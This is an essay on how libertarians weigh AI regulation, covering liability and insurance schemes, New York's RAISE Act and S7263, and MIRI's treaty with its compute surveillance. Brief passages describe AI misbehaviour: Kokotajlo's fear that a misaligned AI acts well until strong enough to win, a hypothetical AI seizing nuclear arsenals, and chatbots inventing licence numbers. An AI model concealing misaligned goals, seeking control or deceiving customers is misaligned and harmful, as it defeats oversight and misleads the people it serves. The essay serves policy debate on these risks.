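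Under Hanson's scheme, courts would look only at harm that had already happened, so no one would need to estimate the chance of extinction. He wanted a policy that would bring large benefits if the risk is high and cost little if it is low. Yudkowsky commented, "If this liability regime were enforced worldwide, I could see it actually helping." LawAI published a similar proposal, under which courts would award punitive damages when an AI causes a small harm that could easily have been an uninsurable catastrophe. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) also recommends compulsory insurance for certain uses of AI.

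The scheme's weakness is that it applies only when somebody gets hurt. When a reader asked what counted as a near miss, Hanson replied that one person must have hurt another in a way they had a duty to avoid. The owners of an AI that took control of several nuclear arsenals and was shut down before harming anyone might therefore owe nothing. The scheme also gives little warning if, as Kokotajlo fears, a misaligned AI behaves well until it is strong enough to win.

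Compulsory insurance could still amount to a ban if no insurer sold a policy that companies could afford. Another LessWrong author at first saw foom liability as a near-total ban but later supported it, suggesting that leading AI companies insure against $10 billion to $100 billion of damage. Assuming an international agreement required this, the author guessed that there was a 55% chance of a leaky ban, which would postpone the largest training runs but let startups exploit gaps in the definitions. The author gave a 20% chance that companies would continue at full speed, and only a 10% chance of the hoped-for result, a delay of a year or two with more safety research. These are one supporter's guesses, but they suggest that foom liability, like a direct ban, would have trouble with definitions and international enforcement.

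### Who sets the probability

The biggest practical difficulty with apocalypse insurance is that somebody has to decide how dangerous each company is, and Hanson's scheme avoids this. Soares suggested using large prediction markets, but they would price extinction as poorly as share prices do, and there are no past extinctions to calculate a rate from. The superforecasters' estimate is 0.38%, while the median researcher in one survey that Jones cites gave 5%, so the same company could be charged $304 trillion or $4,000 trillion.

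This disagreement makes no difference to a company that cannot pay either amount. It would matter a great deal once developers claimed a risk close to 1 in 64,000, because an assessor could put them out of business by raising the estimate slightly. One reader thought this gave officials too much discretion, since they would be punishing people for expected harm rather than harm they had caused. Governments could use the same power against activities that ought to thrive in a free society. This objection to how the price is set is a serious one for libertarians, who usually want rules that leave officials little room for judgment.

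### Small risks

If risking a stranger's life without payment is theft, then drivers, airlines and people who light bonfires are all thieves. Another reader calculated that under one version of apocalypse insurance, anyone with more than a 1 in 25 million chance of destroying the world would owe $1 million a year. If a life is worth $10 million, a 1 in 25 million risk of death costs each person only 40 cents, but it costs eight billion people $3.2 billion.

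Soares accepts that some harms are not worth billing for, because collecting the money would cost more than the harm. According to *The Black Hole Case*, the legal scholar Richard Posner has suggested that people might ask for no compensation when a risk is small enough. The article rejects this, arguing that a life is worth the same however small the chance of losing it. A better reason to ignore everyday risks is that people impose them on each other. Drivers endanger each other about equally, so most of the payments would cancel out. This reason does not apply to an AI company, because its neighbours do not threaten it with extinction in return.

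Rothbard set a stricter rule. In a passage that one of Soares's readers quoted, he wrote that a threat must be "palpable, immediate, and direct" before anyone may use force against it, and that allowing force against vague future threats would excuse every kind of tyranny. Under this rule, nobody may stop AI developers until a particular system is about to attack. Libertarians can reject the rule, as Soares's argument requires, but they cannot then claim that every libertarian principle already permits limits on AI.

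The principle also does not cover some bad outcomes that AI might cause. One reader described a future in which AIs gradually become better than people at every job and outbid them for land and energy, until people have nothing left. If every sale is voluntary, nobody has stolen anything, so libertarian rules would not forbid it. Another reader replied that people could divide ownership of the whole universe among everyone alive now, so that they would have something to sell or rent. The first reader doubted that people would keep their shares for long when AIs were much better at persuading them to sell.

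### People who want AI sooner

Some people would accept the risk without being paid. A patient with a fatal disease might accept a 1% risk of death for a good chance of a cure, and Bostrom argues that even healthy people should often accept much larger risks if superintelligence would greatly lengthen their lives. For these people, the correct price is less than zero. If a life is valued at $10 million, anyone who expects superintelligence to bring them more than about $101,000 worth of benefits should be willing to face a 1% risk of extinction without payment.

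Other people would refuse any amount. One reader said he would take a 16% chance of death for $1 million, but that if he already had $50 million he would not take it for any sum. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) gives some support to people who refuse, since its calculations show that a benevolent planner with ordinary risk aversion would give up almost all consumption to avoid extinction. But nobody can accept the risk of extinction only for themselves. If the developer needs everyone's consent, one refusal can stop it, however many patients are dying. If officials set a standard price, the developer can pay it and endanger people who would never have agreed.

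Libertarians usually think that people may not be harmed without their consent, but that nobody is obliged to take risks to help a stranger. The patient therefore has no right to make other people face extinction, and those who refuse owe the patient nothing. Nozick, however, thought that people who forbid a risky activity for their own safety sometimes owe compensation to those the ban disadvantages, such as an epileptic who may not drive. He did not extend this to someone who plays Russian roulette on other people. Bostrom rejects the comparison of superintelligence to Russian roulette and compares it to surgery instead, but a surgeon needs the patient's consent, and most of the people who would bear the risk of superintelligence have not consented.

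## Which AI rules its holders support and which they oppose

Soares's argument against endangering strangers and RobertM's argument for delay both concern AI systems that could kill everyone, so neither is a reason to regulate a chatbot that drafts a bad will or software that sorts job applications. People who are libertarian except on AI therefore tend to support rules for the few companies that build the most powerful systems and to distrust most other AI bills as they would any new regulation. Their reactions to two New York bills show this difference fairly clearly.

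### A bill for a handful of companies

In June 2025 both houses of New York's legislature passed Assemblyman Alex Bores's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act. In *RTFB* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz went through the text clause by clause and wrote, "I strongly support this bill", although he thought it would not be enough on its own.

Mowshowitz liked how few companies the New York act covered. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computational operations, at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered distilled models, which are smaller models trained to reproduce a frontier model's abilities, if the computing for that cost more than $5 million. Mowshowitz thought xAI's Grok 3 was the only existing model likely to be over the operations limit. When a trade group said the act would drive out New York's 9,000 AI startups, he replied that none of them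 would have to do anything. The LessWrong post *NY State Has a New Frontier Model Bill Quick Takes* also welcomed the act because it covered so few companies.

Before giving outsiders access to a frontier model, a company would have to publish a protocol for reducing the risk of "critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or from an AI that committed a serious crime without meaningful human involvement. The company would also have to report safety incidents within 72 hours and could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of such harm.

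Mowshowitz noted that the fines would not grow with the damage. A first fine could not exceed $10 million, which is 1% of the smallest financial loss that counts as critical harm. But the attorney general could sue before any harm occurred. He also defended the act as cheap to comply with, because most of the companies it covered already did most of what it required. For the same reason, it would do little to provide the time that RobertM wanted. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, published by the legal news site Mondaq in April 2026.

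Scott Alexander came round to California's SB 1047 in a similar way in 2024. He began as a sceptic, then read Mowshowitz's analysis and decided that it was "actually a pretty good bill". He still distrusted the state's senate, and joked in Astral Codex Ten's *Asterisk/Zvi on California's AI Bill* that if it declared the sky blue, he would start to wonder whether it was green.

Some people accept the exception in principle but oppose the bills that would put it into law. Salib, in *Why do believers in AI regulation so often oppose targeted AI legislation?* (2025), describes himself as sceptical of AI regulation in general but in favour of targeted rules against catastrophes. He was puzzled that writers he admired agreed that such rules were needed but opposed each actual bill. His latest example was Kevin Frazier, who had argued against the RAISE Act. Each objection may be sound, but someone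 who objects to every bill has the same effect on the law as an opponent of all AI regulation.

### A bill for every chatbot

New York's Senate Bill S7263 would make companies liable when a chatbot gives "substantive" advice that only a licensed professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, may give. It would apply to anyone who owns, operates or deploys the chatbot, but not to an outside developer who only licenses the technology (Yolin, 2026, *New York Bill Would Create Liability for Chatbot Proprietors Offering Professional Advice*). The law firm Dechert reported that the bill reached its third reading in the Senate in March 2026 and still needed approval from both houses and the governor.

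| | RAISE Act, as passed in June 2025 | S7263 |
|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Developers that have spent $100 million on training compute | Anyone who owns, operates or deploys a chatbot |
| Harm covered | 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage | Any actual damage from the advice |
| Who can sue | The attorney general | The person harmed |
| Money at stake | Fines of up to $10 million, then $30 million | Actual damages, plus legal costs if the violation was wilful |

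Yudkowsky, Mowshowitz and Dean Ball each shared a post saying that New York's S7263 would ban AI from answering questions related to several licensed professions, and added complaints about state legislatures. Reason's *This Bill in New York State Would Protect Lawyers From AI Competition* (2026) makes the public-choice objection in its headline. A committee of lawyers supported the bill in the New York State Bar Association's *AI No. 1 Memo in Support S7263 A6545* (2026), arguing that unregulated chatbots can mislead the public and expose consumers to harm. The lawyers had an interest in restricting a competitor, but they also see how bad legal advice harms people.

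A LessWrong user accused the three men of spreading an exaggeration, and blamed it on a self-serving fondness among rationalists and technology workers for stories about stupid public servants. The bill's sponsor also said chatbots could still give advice as long as they did not pose as licensed professionals. Other users read the text and found it broader than she claimed. One thought an owner could sue if a chatbot suggested a home remedy for a sick dog and the dog died. American courts strongly protect advice that consists only of speech, so judges might have applied the bill more narrowly. Even so, many companies would probably have made their chatbots refuse such questions rather than pay to defend a lawsuit.

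S7263 also conflicts with Yudkowsky's default rule about willing and informed customers, because a company would remain liable even if it told customers they were talking to a machine. But his rule doesn't settle the matter, since someone who knows that the adviser is a machine may not know how often it is wrong. A chatbot that invents a licence number, as some have done, is deceiving its customer, and even a minimal state punishes fraud. A libertarian could therefore support the bill as its sponsor described it but oppose its actual text.

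### Permission to release the strongest models

Mowshowitz will accept rules that go far beyond disclosure for the most powerful models. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* reports that in spring 2026 the White House asked Anthropic not to give more companies access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Anthropic complied, although the White House had no specific legal authority to block a release. Officials were also considering a system in which companies would need permission to release any highly capable model.

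In *The AI Ad Hoc Prior Restraint Era Begins* (2026), Mowshowitz wrote that a preclearance system would be good, and eventually necessary, if it covered only the biggest models of the leading companies and had formal procedures that were hard to abuse. He expected even a well-designed version to slow the spread of useful AI, favour companies with connections and give foreign customers a reason to avoid American models.

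He opposed the informality of the White House's veto because a veto without published rules rewards insiders, leaves companies unable to plan and invites corruption. He partly blamed people who had fought every earlier attempt to write rules, because a government with no plan improvises in a crisis. He suggested working through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal body that had testing agreements with five companies, though bad test results had so far carried no penalty. He admitted that earlier proposals were premature and that it might still be too early for rules, but thought that rules for a technology improving this fast would come either too early or too late.

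### Kokotajlo's minimum and maximum

In the 2024 discussion under Tabarrok's post, Kokotajlo wrote that if he had a megaphone he would not use it to shout "More regulation of AI!" He wanted only rules that he thought would work and that companies would find hard to capture. When a reader asked which rules he meant, he described a range of them.

At a minimum, companies would tell the public what their internal systems can do, so that nobody could run a secret AGI project. They would also publish what abilities, goals and constraints their AIs are supposed to have, and why they believe the AIs have them. If a company could say only that it had trained its AI to behave and had seen no evidence of deception, everyone would know it had no better argument. The RAISE Act falls short of this minimum. It requires a protocol only before outsiders get access, so a company could use a model internally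 without one, and it doesn't require an explanation of what goals the model should have.

The strictest rules would put all AGI research in a single United Nations project. A diverse group of countries could watch the work, vote on each major training run and send their own experts to debate whether each one was safe.

Kokotajlo said he would also be happy with a pause, but he thought companies were too powerful to let it happen. He thought some of the other proposals were better and more realistic. The appeal of a pause was that simpler rules are harder to corrupt. If a law requires tests and safeguards, somebody must decide which tests to run, what counts as a failure and which fixes are good enough. The companies employ many of the people who understand those questions, so they can influence the answers. A ban on training above a fixed amount of compute leaves much less to negotiate.

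He feared that the popular mix of tests and safeguards would produce a "selective pause" that held back everyone except the large companies that most needed restraining. He left OpenAI partly because he had become disillusioned with that approach.

A plain pause is only somewhat safer from lobbying. Companies can argue about where the limit should be, and simple thresholds quickly gain additions, such as the RAISE Act's separate clause on distilled models. Armed forces would also ask for an exemption. In the same discussion, Rudi C objected that governments would carry on in secret while everyone else stopped, citing the history of nuclear technology. Kokotajlo answered that most supporters want a pause that binds the leading companies, which addresses corporate privilege but not a government's own programme. His UN project would address that by letting rival countries watch each other, but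 it would have no outside competitors.

### What Dean Ball accepts

Ball most fears a national monopoly, which is close to a single public AGI project. He writes in *Before Leviathan Wakes* that he is a libertarian in most ways that matter for policy and regards the state as a tragic necessity. He opposes new laws on algorithmic discrimination, addictive design, pricing and misinformation. He also opposes taxes or rules to protect jobs from AI, and any pause or ban on developing it.

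His objections to rules on bias are the most detailed. In *Texas Plows Ahead* (2025), published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he called a Texas bill against algorithmic discrimination by far the most aggressive AI regulation with a serious chance of becoming law, ahead even of SB 1047. In *On Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, also published there, he argues that regulators should compare software with the people who would otherwise make the decision. For example, a program might reject 30% of applicants from one group and 20% from another, when human managers would have rejected 35% and 20%. A regulator who looked only at the program would see discrimination, but banning it would leave the first group worse off. This is a good argument against judging software in isolation, but not against regulation, since a law could require the comparison.

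Ball supports one kind of AI rule, meant to reduce the risk that people will use advanced AI to cause a catastrophe. He has in mind cyberattacks on hospitals, banks and power plants and, probably soon, the development of biological weapons. He argues that mass death and destruction are bad, and that defending against them is one of the main purposes of a state. He also argues that companies have too little incentive to prevent them because, as Soares argued, the damage can exceed everything a company owns. Ball's example is $5 trillion of damage done with a model from Anthropic, which he valued at $800 billion.

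Ball's last reason is that national-security officials will get involved whatever libertarians want. He expects them to try to keep the best AI for themselves once they understand it, which would give the state a new instrument of tyranny and deprive everyone else of the benefits. He thinks most libertarians who share this fear have responded by denying that the risks exist, which gains a little time at best. He would rather define a limited role for the state now, with private institutions between it and the AI companies. He describes the aim in Tyler Cowen's words, "sustainable methods of perpetual interference".

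Ball doesn't hold the AI exception as defined here, because he rejects strong limits on development and is sceptical that AI itself will try to kill people. Mowshowitz said that Ball's arguments would apply even more to any existential risk worth worrying about. This is clearly true of the bankruptcy argument. The RAISE Act also already covers an AI that commits a serious crime on its own, a case between human misuse and an AI takeover. But Ball's fourth reason is grounds for caution about state power at every level of danger, since governments are more tempted to monopolise more dangerous systems.

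### Gebru and Torres's criticism

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres object to the whole tradition behind this debate. They coined the acronym TESCREAL for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism (the view that influencing the far future is a key moral priority). In a 2024 article in *First Monday*, they argue that the values driving much of the effort to build AGI come from the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century, and that its racism, ableism and other prejudices persist in that effort. In their view, the resulting systems harm marginalised groups and concentrate power, while developers talk about "safety" and "benefiting humanity" to escape accountability.

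Jaiswal (2025), in *The TESCREAL Bundle*, summarises an article that concludes researchers should build systems for defined tasks and not attempt AGI. Jaiswal emphasises that AGI's applications are "undefined". Engineers can test an X-ray-reading program on X-rays, but they cannot write a complete set of tests for a system that is supposed to do anything.

The genealogy is partly right, since the Extropians' mailing list did lead to LessWrong. The mention of eugenics is also understandable, given proposals from the community such as Wei Dai's idea of waiting for a generation of cloned or genetically selected geniuses. Selecting embryos with the parents' consent is different from the compulsory sterilisation that eugenicists promoted, though critics may doubt that the difference is large enough. The origins of an idea don't show whether superintelligence would be dangerous, and I. J. Good's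 argument about an intelligence explosion doesn't depend on the politics of the people who later repeated it.

Gebru and Torres are closer to Yudkowsky than to OpenAI on what companies should build. Like them, Yudkowsky wants companies to stop trying to build a general system that nobody knows how to test. Gebru and Torres's charge that safety talk helps developers escape accountability therefore applies better to companies that warn about AGI while racing to build it than to people who want governments to stop those companies.

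A stronger objection is that the RAISE Act does nothing for people whom AI harms now, such as someone whom biased software turns down for a job or a chatbot advises badly. The act's supporters also argue for it partly by saying that companies already do most of what it asks. One reply is that ordinary law already covers such harms, and Ball expects existing law and private initiative to settle most cases. But he also calls existing law often confusing, overbroad or outdated, which is a problem for anyone who has to rely on it. A better reply is that the industry doesn't treat catastrophe rules as harmless. Mowshowitz reports that the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz circulated a memo against the RAISE Act and tried to stop it before the vote.

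Concern about extinction need not displace work on other harms. Bores, who introduced the RAISE Act, also sponsored a bill restricting chatbots that talk to children about mental health. According to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* (2026), the Assembly passed it unanimously a year after the RAISE Act. One legislature is a small sample, but the example also helps the critics. Bores worries about catastrophic AI and supports broad regulation, so fear of catastrophe does not by itself explain why holders of the exception want so few other rules, but their general distrust of regulation does.

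## How much surveillance enforcement would need

New York's RAISE Act needs little policing, because the companies it covers write and publish their own safety protocols. The worldwide halt that Yudkowsky and Soares want would need more, because somebody would have to check that no company, army or group of enthusiasts was secretly training a more powerful AI. How intrusive those checks must be depends mainly on how much computing power a dangerous AI requires. As long as it takes thousands of specialised chips, inspectors can watch the buildings that house them and leave nearly everyone else alone, but if a home computer were ever enough, they would have to watch everyone who owned one.

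The most detailed plan comes from MIRI. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted the articles of a treaty, many of them modelled on nuclear and chemical weapons agreements. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require advance approval for runs above 10^22. They call these numbers guesses, and chose low ones because nobody can tell from the size of a training run what the resulting AI will be able to do. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the higher limit. People could keep using those models but not retrain them heavily. The United States and China would govern the treaty through an Executive Council, which other powers might join later, and a technical body would coordinate the inspections.

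Yudkowsky's proposal in *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* was shorter and harsher. He wanted to shut down large computing clusters, cap training compute and lower the cap as algorithms improved, and track every graphics processing unit (GPU) sold, because companies train AI on these chips. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, he and Soares suggested making it illegal to keep more than eight of the best 2024 chips without international monitoring.

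### Data centres and chip sales

Registering data centres is the mildest measure. Under MIRI's draft, each country would have 120 days to list its clusters of AI chips, with their locations, types, numbers and connections, and would then update the list every 90 days. This would affect the companies, universities and government agencies that own the clusters. Inspectors would learn where the chips are and who runs them, but not what they are used for. Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned.

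The biggest sites hardly need registering, since their size and electricity use make them easy to find. Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies could probably find sites with the computing power of as few as 10,000 H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. They are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be hard to find. A country could therefore hide a project by splitting it among small sites, so the draft also tracks the chips.

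Yudkowsky's demand to track all GPUs, read literally, includes the graphics cards that people buy for video games. The MIRI plan is narrower. Inspectors would follow each new AI chip from the factory until it was installed in a declared facility. Owners would have to give 14 days' notice before moving chips and wait for permission, and a broken chip would count as a working one until inspectors certified its destruction. But governments would only have to make "reasonable efforts" to notice people collecting chips in small numbers. Officials would monitor manufacturers, dealers and buyers, and would learn who owns AI chips and where they send them.

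This is practical because so few companies make the chips. Nvidia designs the vast majority, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a machine needed to produce them. Two or three firms dominate the market for the fast memory that AI chips use. Monitoring can therefore stay narrow for now, though Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China is developing its own supply chain. Monitoring production also doesn't help with chips already sold. Governments would have to find those through sales records, electricity use, interviews with technicians and, if they suspected smuggling, police investigations.

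### Training runs

Inspecting a training run is much more intrusive, because inspectors learn what somebody is doing with the chips. Before starting a run above 10^22 FLOP, a developer would have to show the technical body all its training code and data. American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to check that the code used only techniques on an approved list, then approve the run in writing. Developers would also hand over copies of the model on request.

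Training data can contain medical records, bank details and trade secrets, so the draft requires access to be supervised and logged, and it bars inspectors from taking away storage devices or data. But the technical body must pass everything it learns, unfiltered, to the United States and China, so a French company training a medical model would in effect be reporting to two foreign governments.

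People who only use AI would see less change. They could keep using existing chatbots, and inspectors would check that data centres were running finished models, not training new ones. Training requires chips to exchange data much faster than running a finished model does, so inspectors could allow only slow connections between chips. No one would need to read what users typed. Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes hardware that reports directly to an international agency how much computing it does, which also wouldn't reveal users' conversations.

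That protection for users depends on the finished models being unable to do dangerous AI research. If they could, inspectors would need to tell research from ordinary use, which might mean examining what people ask. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing AIs were not obviously capable enough for this to matter, and wrote that nobody knew how hard such monitoring would be. If companies are close to automating AI research, as the signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" warned, the distinction between training and use could soon become less helpful.

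### Privately owned chips

A limit on unmonitored hardware affects people outside the AI industry. MIRI's draft would require monitoring for any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. Very few individuals own that much computing power, though a university department or a small firm might. Some owners would have to move their chips into a monitored data centre and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

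The limit of 16 follows from the training thresholds. On optimistic assumptions, someone with an undeclared cluster of 16 H100s could reach the lower threshold of 10^22 operations in about a week, but would need two years to reach the ban threshold of 10^24.

For a libertarian, this is harder to accept than inspecting a large AI company. Someone who uses 20 H100s to forecast the weather has endangered nobody, so Soares's principle that nobody may impose deadly risks on others without paying gives no reason to search them. Officials would search them because they can't otherwise tell the forecaster from someone training an AI. Libertarians usually reject that reasoning when governments apply it to cash, guns or encrypted messages. A consequentialist could accept it here if the searches were few and the danger great, but would have to reconsider if the limit fell far enough to cover ordinary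 computers.

### Researchers

Restrictions on research would involve watching people as well as machines. Under MIRI's draft, the technical body would control or prohibit work on better general training methods, on training spread across many small sites, and on faster AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain legal. Yudkowsky and Soares also argue in their book that governments should ban the publication of research on more efficient AI techniques.

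American and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics or were working on related ones, and so learn what they know and what they are thinking about. Governments would track where these people worked, and auditors would work inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom only hundreds may be critical, and that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences. Tens of millions may have some basic technical knowledge of AI. The conference-goers are fewer than one in 100,000 of the world's population, but a government that wanted to be certain would have to look at many more people.

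Scher and colleagues write that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but they point to precedents such as the American Atomic Energy Act of 1946, under which information about making atomic weapons is secret from the moment somebody thinks of it. They also cite export rules that treated strong encryption as a weapon until 1996. That example is unlikely to reassure libertarians. Hal Finney, a regular on the Extropians' mailing list, helped to write the encryption program PGP. American officials investigated PGP's creator under those rules, but encryption spread anyway.

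### Countries that refuse

The most intrusive measures apply to governments. A treaty member under suspicion would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours if the Executive Council demanded it, up to 20 times a year. But the council could demand an inspection only by consensus, so either the United States or China could block an inspection of itself. The two countries would have to monitor each other largely with their own satellites, spies and informers, and the draft would offer whistleblowers asylum. Intelligence agencies would learn military and industrial secrets unrelated to AI, as they already do.

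Countries outside the treaty would be unable to buy AI chips or the machines that make them, and could face sanctions. If a country still tried to build a superintelligence, the draft treats pre-emptive action as self-defence. Yudkowsky wrote more bluntly in TIME that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, and that nuclear powers should accept some risk of nuclear war to stop large training runs. DatacenterDynamics, a trade publication, headlined its report *Be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike*.

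Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum argued about whether this would mean war. One pointed out that Israel had bombed an unfinished reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a suspected one in Syria in 2007 without starting a war. Another replied that in both cases a nuclear power had attacked a country without nuclear weapons, and that nobody was proposing to bomb Russia. This is a good objection to a treaty that leaves out China or Russia. If the major powers joined, most targets would be weaker countries, and a supporter of Yudkowsky's proposal expected diplomacy or sanctions to persuade most of them. A LessWrong commenter on *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* worried about this imbalance and called it "GPU imperialism".

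The readers also disagreed about whether the danger justifies such a threat. One thought the policy made sense for someone as sure of doom as Yudkowsky but was "absolutely insane" for anyone who put the risk below 20%. A war between nuclear powers might kill hundreds of millions of people or more, so the threat is worth making only if it greatly reduces the chance of something worse and is very unlikely to start such a war.

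### Why the reach may grow

A compute limit restrains what AI can do only as long as a given ability takes a fixed amount of computing, and researchers keep finding ways to train equally good models with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the number of operations needed falls to a third each year. After five years, an ability that once required 10^24 FLOP would require about 4 × 10^21. That is below the draft's lower threshold, so the developer would not have to tell anyone. The 16 H100s that would once have needed two years to do the training would finish it in three days.

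To make the job take two years again, governments would have to reduce the permitted cluster 243-fold, to about a fifteenth of one H100's computing power, which is less than an expensive gaming card has.

The estimate comes from Ho and colleagues (2024) at Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI. They studied language models released between 2012 and 2023, and their uncertainty range is a 1.8-fold to 5.3-fold improvement each year. Dario Amodei guessed in a 2025 essay on chip exports that the rate had reached about four-fold. The table shows how each rate would affect a limit of 10^24 FLOP.

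| Yearly improvement | FLOP needed after five years | Time on 16 H100s after five years | Years until 10^22 FLOP is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 5 × 10^22 | 37 days | 7.8 |
| 3-fold | 4 × 10^21 | 3 days | 4.2 |
| 4-fold | 1 × 10^21 | 17 hours | 3.3 |
| 5.3-fold | 2 × 10^20 | 4 hours | 2.8 |

Algorithmic progress is also uneven. Ho and colleagues found that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computing needed for a given level of performance about seven-fold. Another advance like that could undermine a treaty with little warning.

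These figures come from a period when companies were hiring more researchers and buying more computing power every year to run experiments, so they don't predict what would happen under a treaty. A ban on the research would slow algorithmic improvement, perhaps greatly, which is MIRI's main reason for wanting one. Scher and colleagues expect that without a ban, consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that governments could monitor all of these computers, and think it would be morally undesirable to try. Their plan therefore accepts close surveillance of a few thousand researchers to avoid surveillance of everybody. If some research continued despite the ban and algorithms kept improving, governments would have to choose between wider surveillance and giving up the limit.

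### Bostrom's vulnerable world

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers what governments would need to do if anybody could cause a catastrophe. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put it back.

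Nuclear weapons could have been one if they had been easier to build. They require several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are very hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have built a bomb from a battery, some metal and two sheets of glass. Physicists could not have kept the method secret for long, and some of the world's billions of people would have wanted to destroy a city.

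His hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world becomes much better governed. At present, police cannot reliably stop every individual, no institution can reliably make countries cooperate, and a few people would cause mass destruction if they could. By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of humanity. He describes four types of vulnerability:

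- Type 1: a technology makes mass destruction easy for individuals or small groups, like the imaginary home-made bomb.
- Type 2a: a technology gives states or other powerful actors a strong reason to cause a catastrophe, for example because whoever strikes first in a nuclear war would win safely.
- Type 2b: a great many people each have a reason to do slight damage that adds up to a disaster, as in a much worse version of global warming.
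- Type 0: a technology has a hidden danger and destroys civilisation by accident, even though the people using it took ordinary care.

In a note, Bostrom gives a race to build superintelligence as an example of a Type 2a problem. He thinks Type 2a problems need international agreement, and is unsure whether watching citizens would help. But if better algorithms let individuals train dangerous systems at home, AI would also become a Type 1 problem, which he thinks may require states to monitor people closely enough to stop anyone who starts preparing an attack.

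To illustrate such monitoring, Bostrom imagines everyone wearing a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones that record continuously. AI software watches the recordings and alerts a "freedom officer" to anything suspicious, and the officer can question the wearer or send the police. Bostrom calculates that if this cost about $140 per person a year, it would take less than 1% of world output. For 8 billion people, that would be $1.1 trillion, or about 0.9% of the world output the IMF forecasts for 2026. The $140 is the price at which the system would become affordable, not an estimate of its present cost. He gave the tag an Orwellian name to remind readers how governments might use it.

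Bostrom does not recommend the tag. He treats the hypothesis as an open question, though he thinks nobody should be confident that it is false. He says the possibility that it is true is one reason to want stronger policing and global governance, but he doesn't judge whether it outweighs the reasons against them. Those include the risk of despots who could never lose power and of a world government controlled by a bad ideology. He does suggest that states might need to prepare such a system before a danger appeared and leave it mostly unused, because building it would take years. He concedes that this would be "turnkey totalitarianism", a system that a later government could switch on.

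A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, complained that critics misread Bostrom. The commenter said Bostrom claims only that mass surveillance would be necessary if a single person could cause a pandemic that killed billions. That reading is slightly too narrow, because Bostrom's summary for policymakers extends the claim to other discoveries that would let individuals kill hundreds of millions.

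Hanson doubted that the world was becoming vulnerable in this way. In his reply on Overcoming Bias, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he said he had yet to see data showing that small groups could do more damage over time. He also warned that "bad cases make bad law", meaning that rules designed for extreme scenarios often work badly. Falling training costs partly answer his request for data, because they show that a given AI ability is becoming cheaper, but they don't show that small groups are doing more harm with it.

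### The fear of a world state

Peter Thiel makes a related argument in religious terms. In a 2025 interview with New York Times columnist Ross Douthat, and in lectures that year, he argued that people frightened of nuclear war, engineered diseases, climate change or AI will accept a world government that promises to protect them. He expects that government to be a tyranny that ends technological progress. In his version, the Antichrist takes power by talking constantly about Armageddon, which is why he mentioned Yudkowsky as the kind of person he had in mind.

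His argument also works without the theology. Governments often keep emergency powers after the emergency, and people could not escape a world state by moving to another country. The MIRI draft offers some support for his fear. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could immediately tighten the limits on computing and research, although the change would lapse after thirty days without the council's approval. The treaty also has no end date. Scher and colleagues suggest that world leaders might wait to lift the restrictions until they had dealt with unemployment and the concentration of power, and governments might never agree that they had dealt with them.

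The draft does not describe a world state, however. The council would have no army or police force of its own, and the United States and China could each veto its decisions. It looks more like an arms-control treaty that gives two countries unusual privileges. Thiel's argument also doesn't show that the danger is imaginary, since a tyrant can exploit a justified fear as easily as an exaggerated one. Douthat also challenged Thiel on his own role as a co-founder of Palantir, whose software governments use to analyse data about people.

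Bostrom anticipated the worry about totalitarianism. He argued that a surveillance system designed carefully in calm times might reduce that risk if it replaced a worse one that governments would otherwise build in a panic. Mowshowitz gives a similar reason for discussing a pause early. Whether this argument persuades a libertarian depends on how likely the panic is, because if no crisis comes, the careful system will have created a danger for nothing.

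### Nuclear inspectors, private chips and AI surveillance

Defenders of an AI treaty compare it to nuclear inspection. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities with about 1,400 cameras and visits from inspectors, and most people never notice. This is good evidence that an international agency can watch a dangerous industry for decades without watching the public. But India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea acquired nuclear weapons despite the international system. Although the world survived those failures, Scher and colleagues think a single unauthorised superintelligence could be fatal. An AI agency would therefore have to be stricter than the IAEA, and the material it guarded would become easier to obtain as algorithms improved.

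Libertarians may also dislike the comparison because many of them blame nuclear regulators for nearly stopping reactor construction. MIRI's treaty is meant to stop the most advanced AI work, so the equivalent failure would be inspectors also delaying harmless medical software. MIRI tries to prevent this in the draft by exempting specialised applications.

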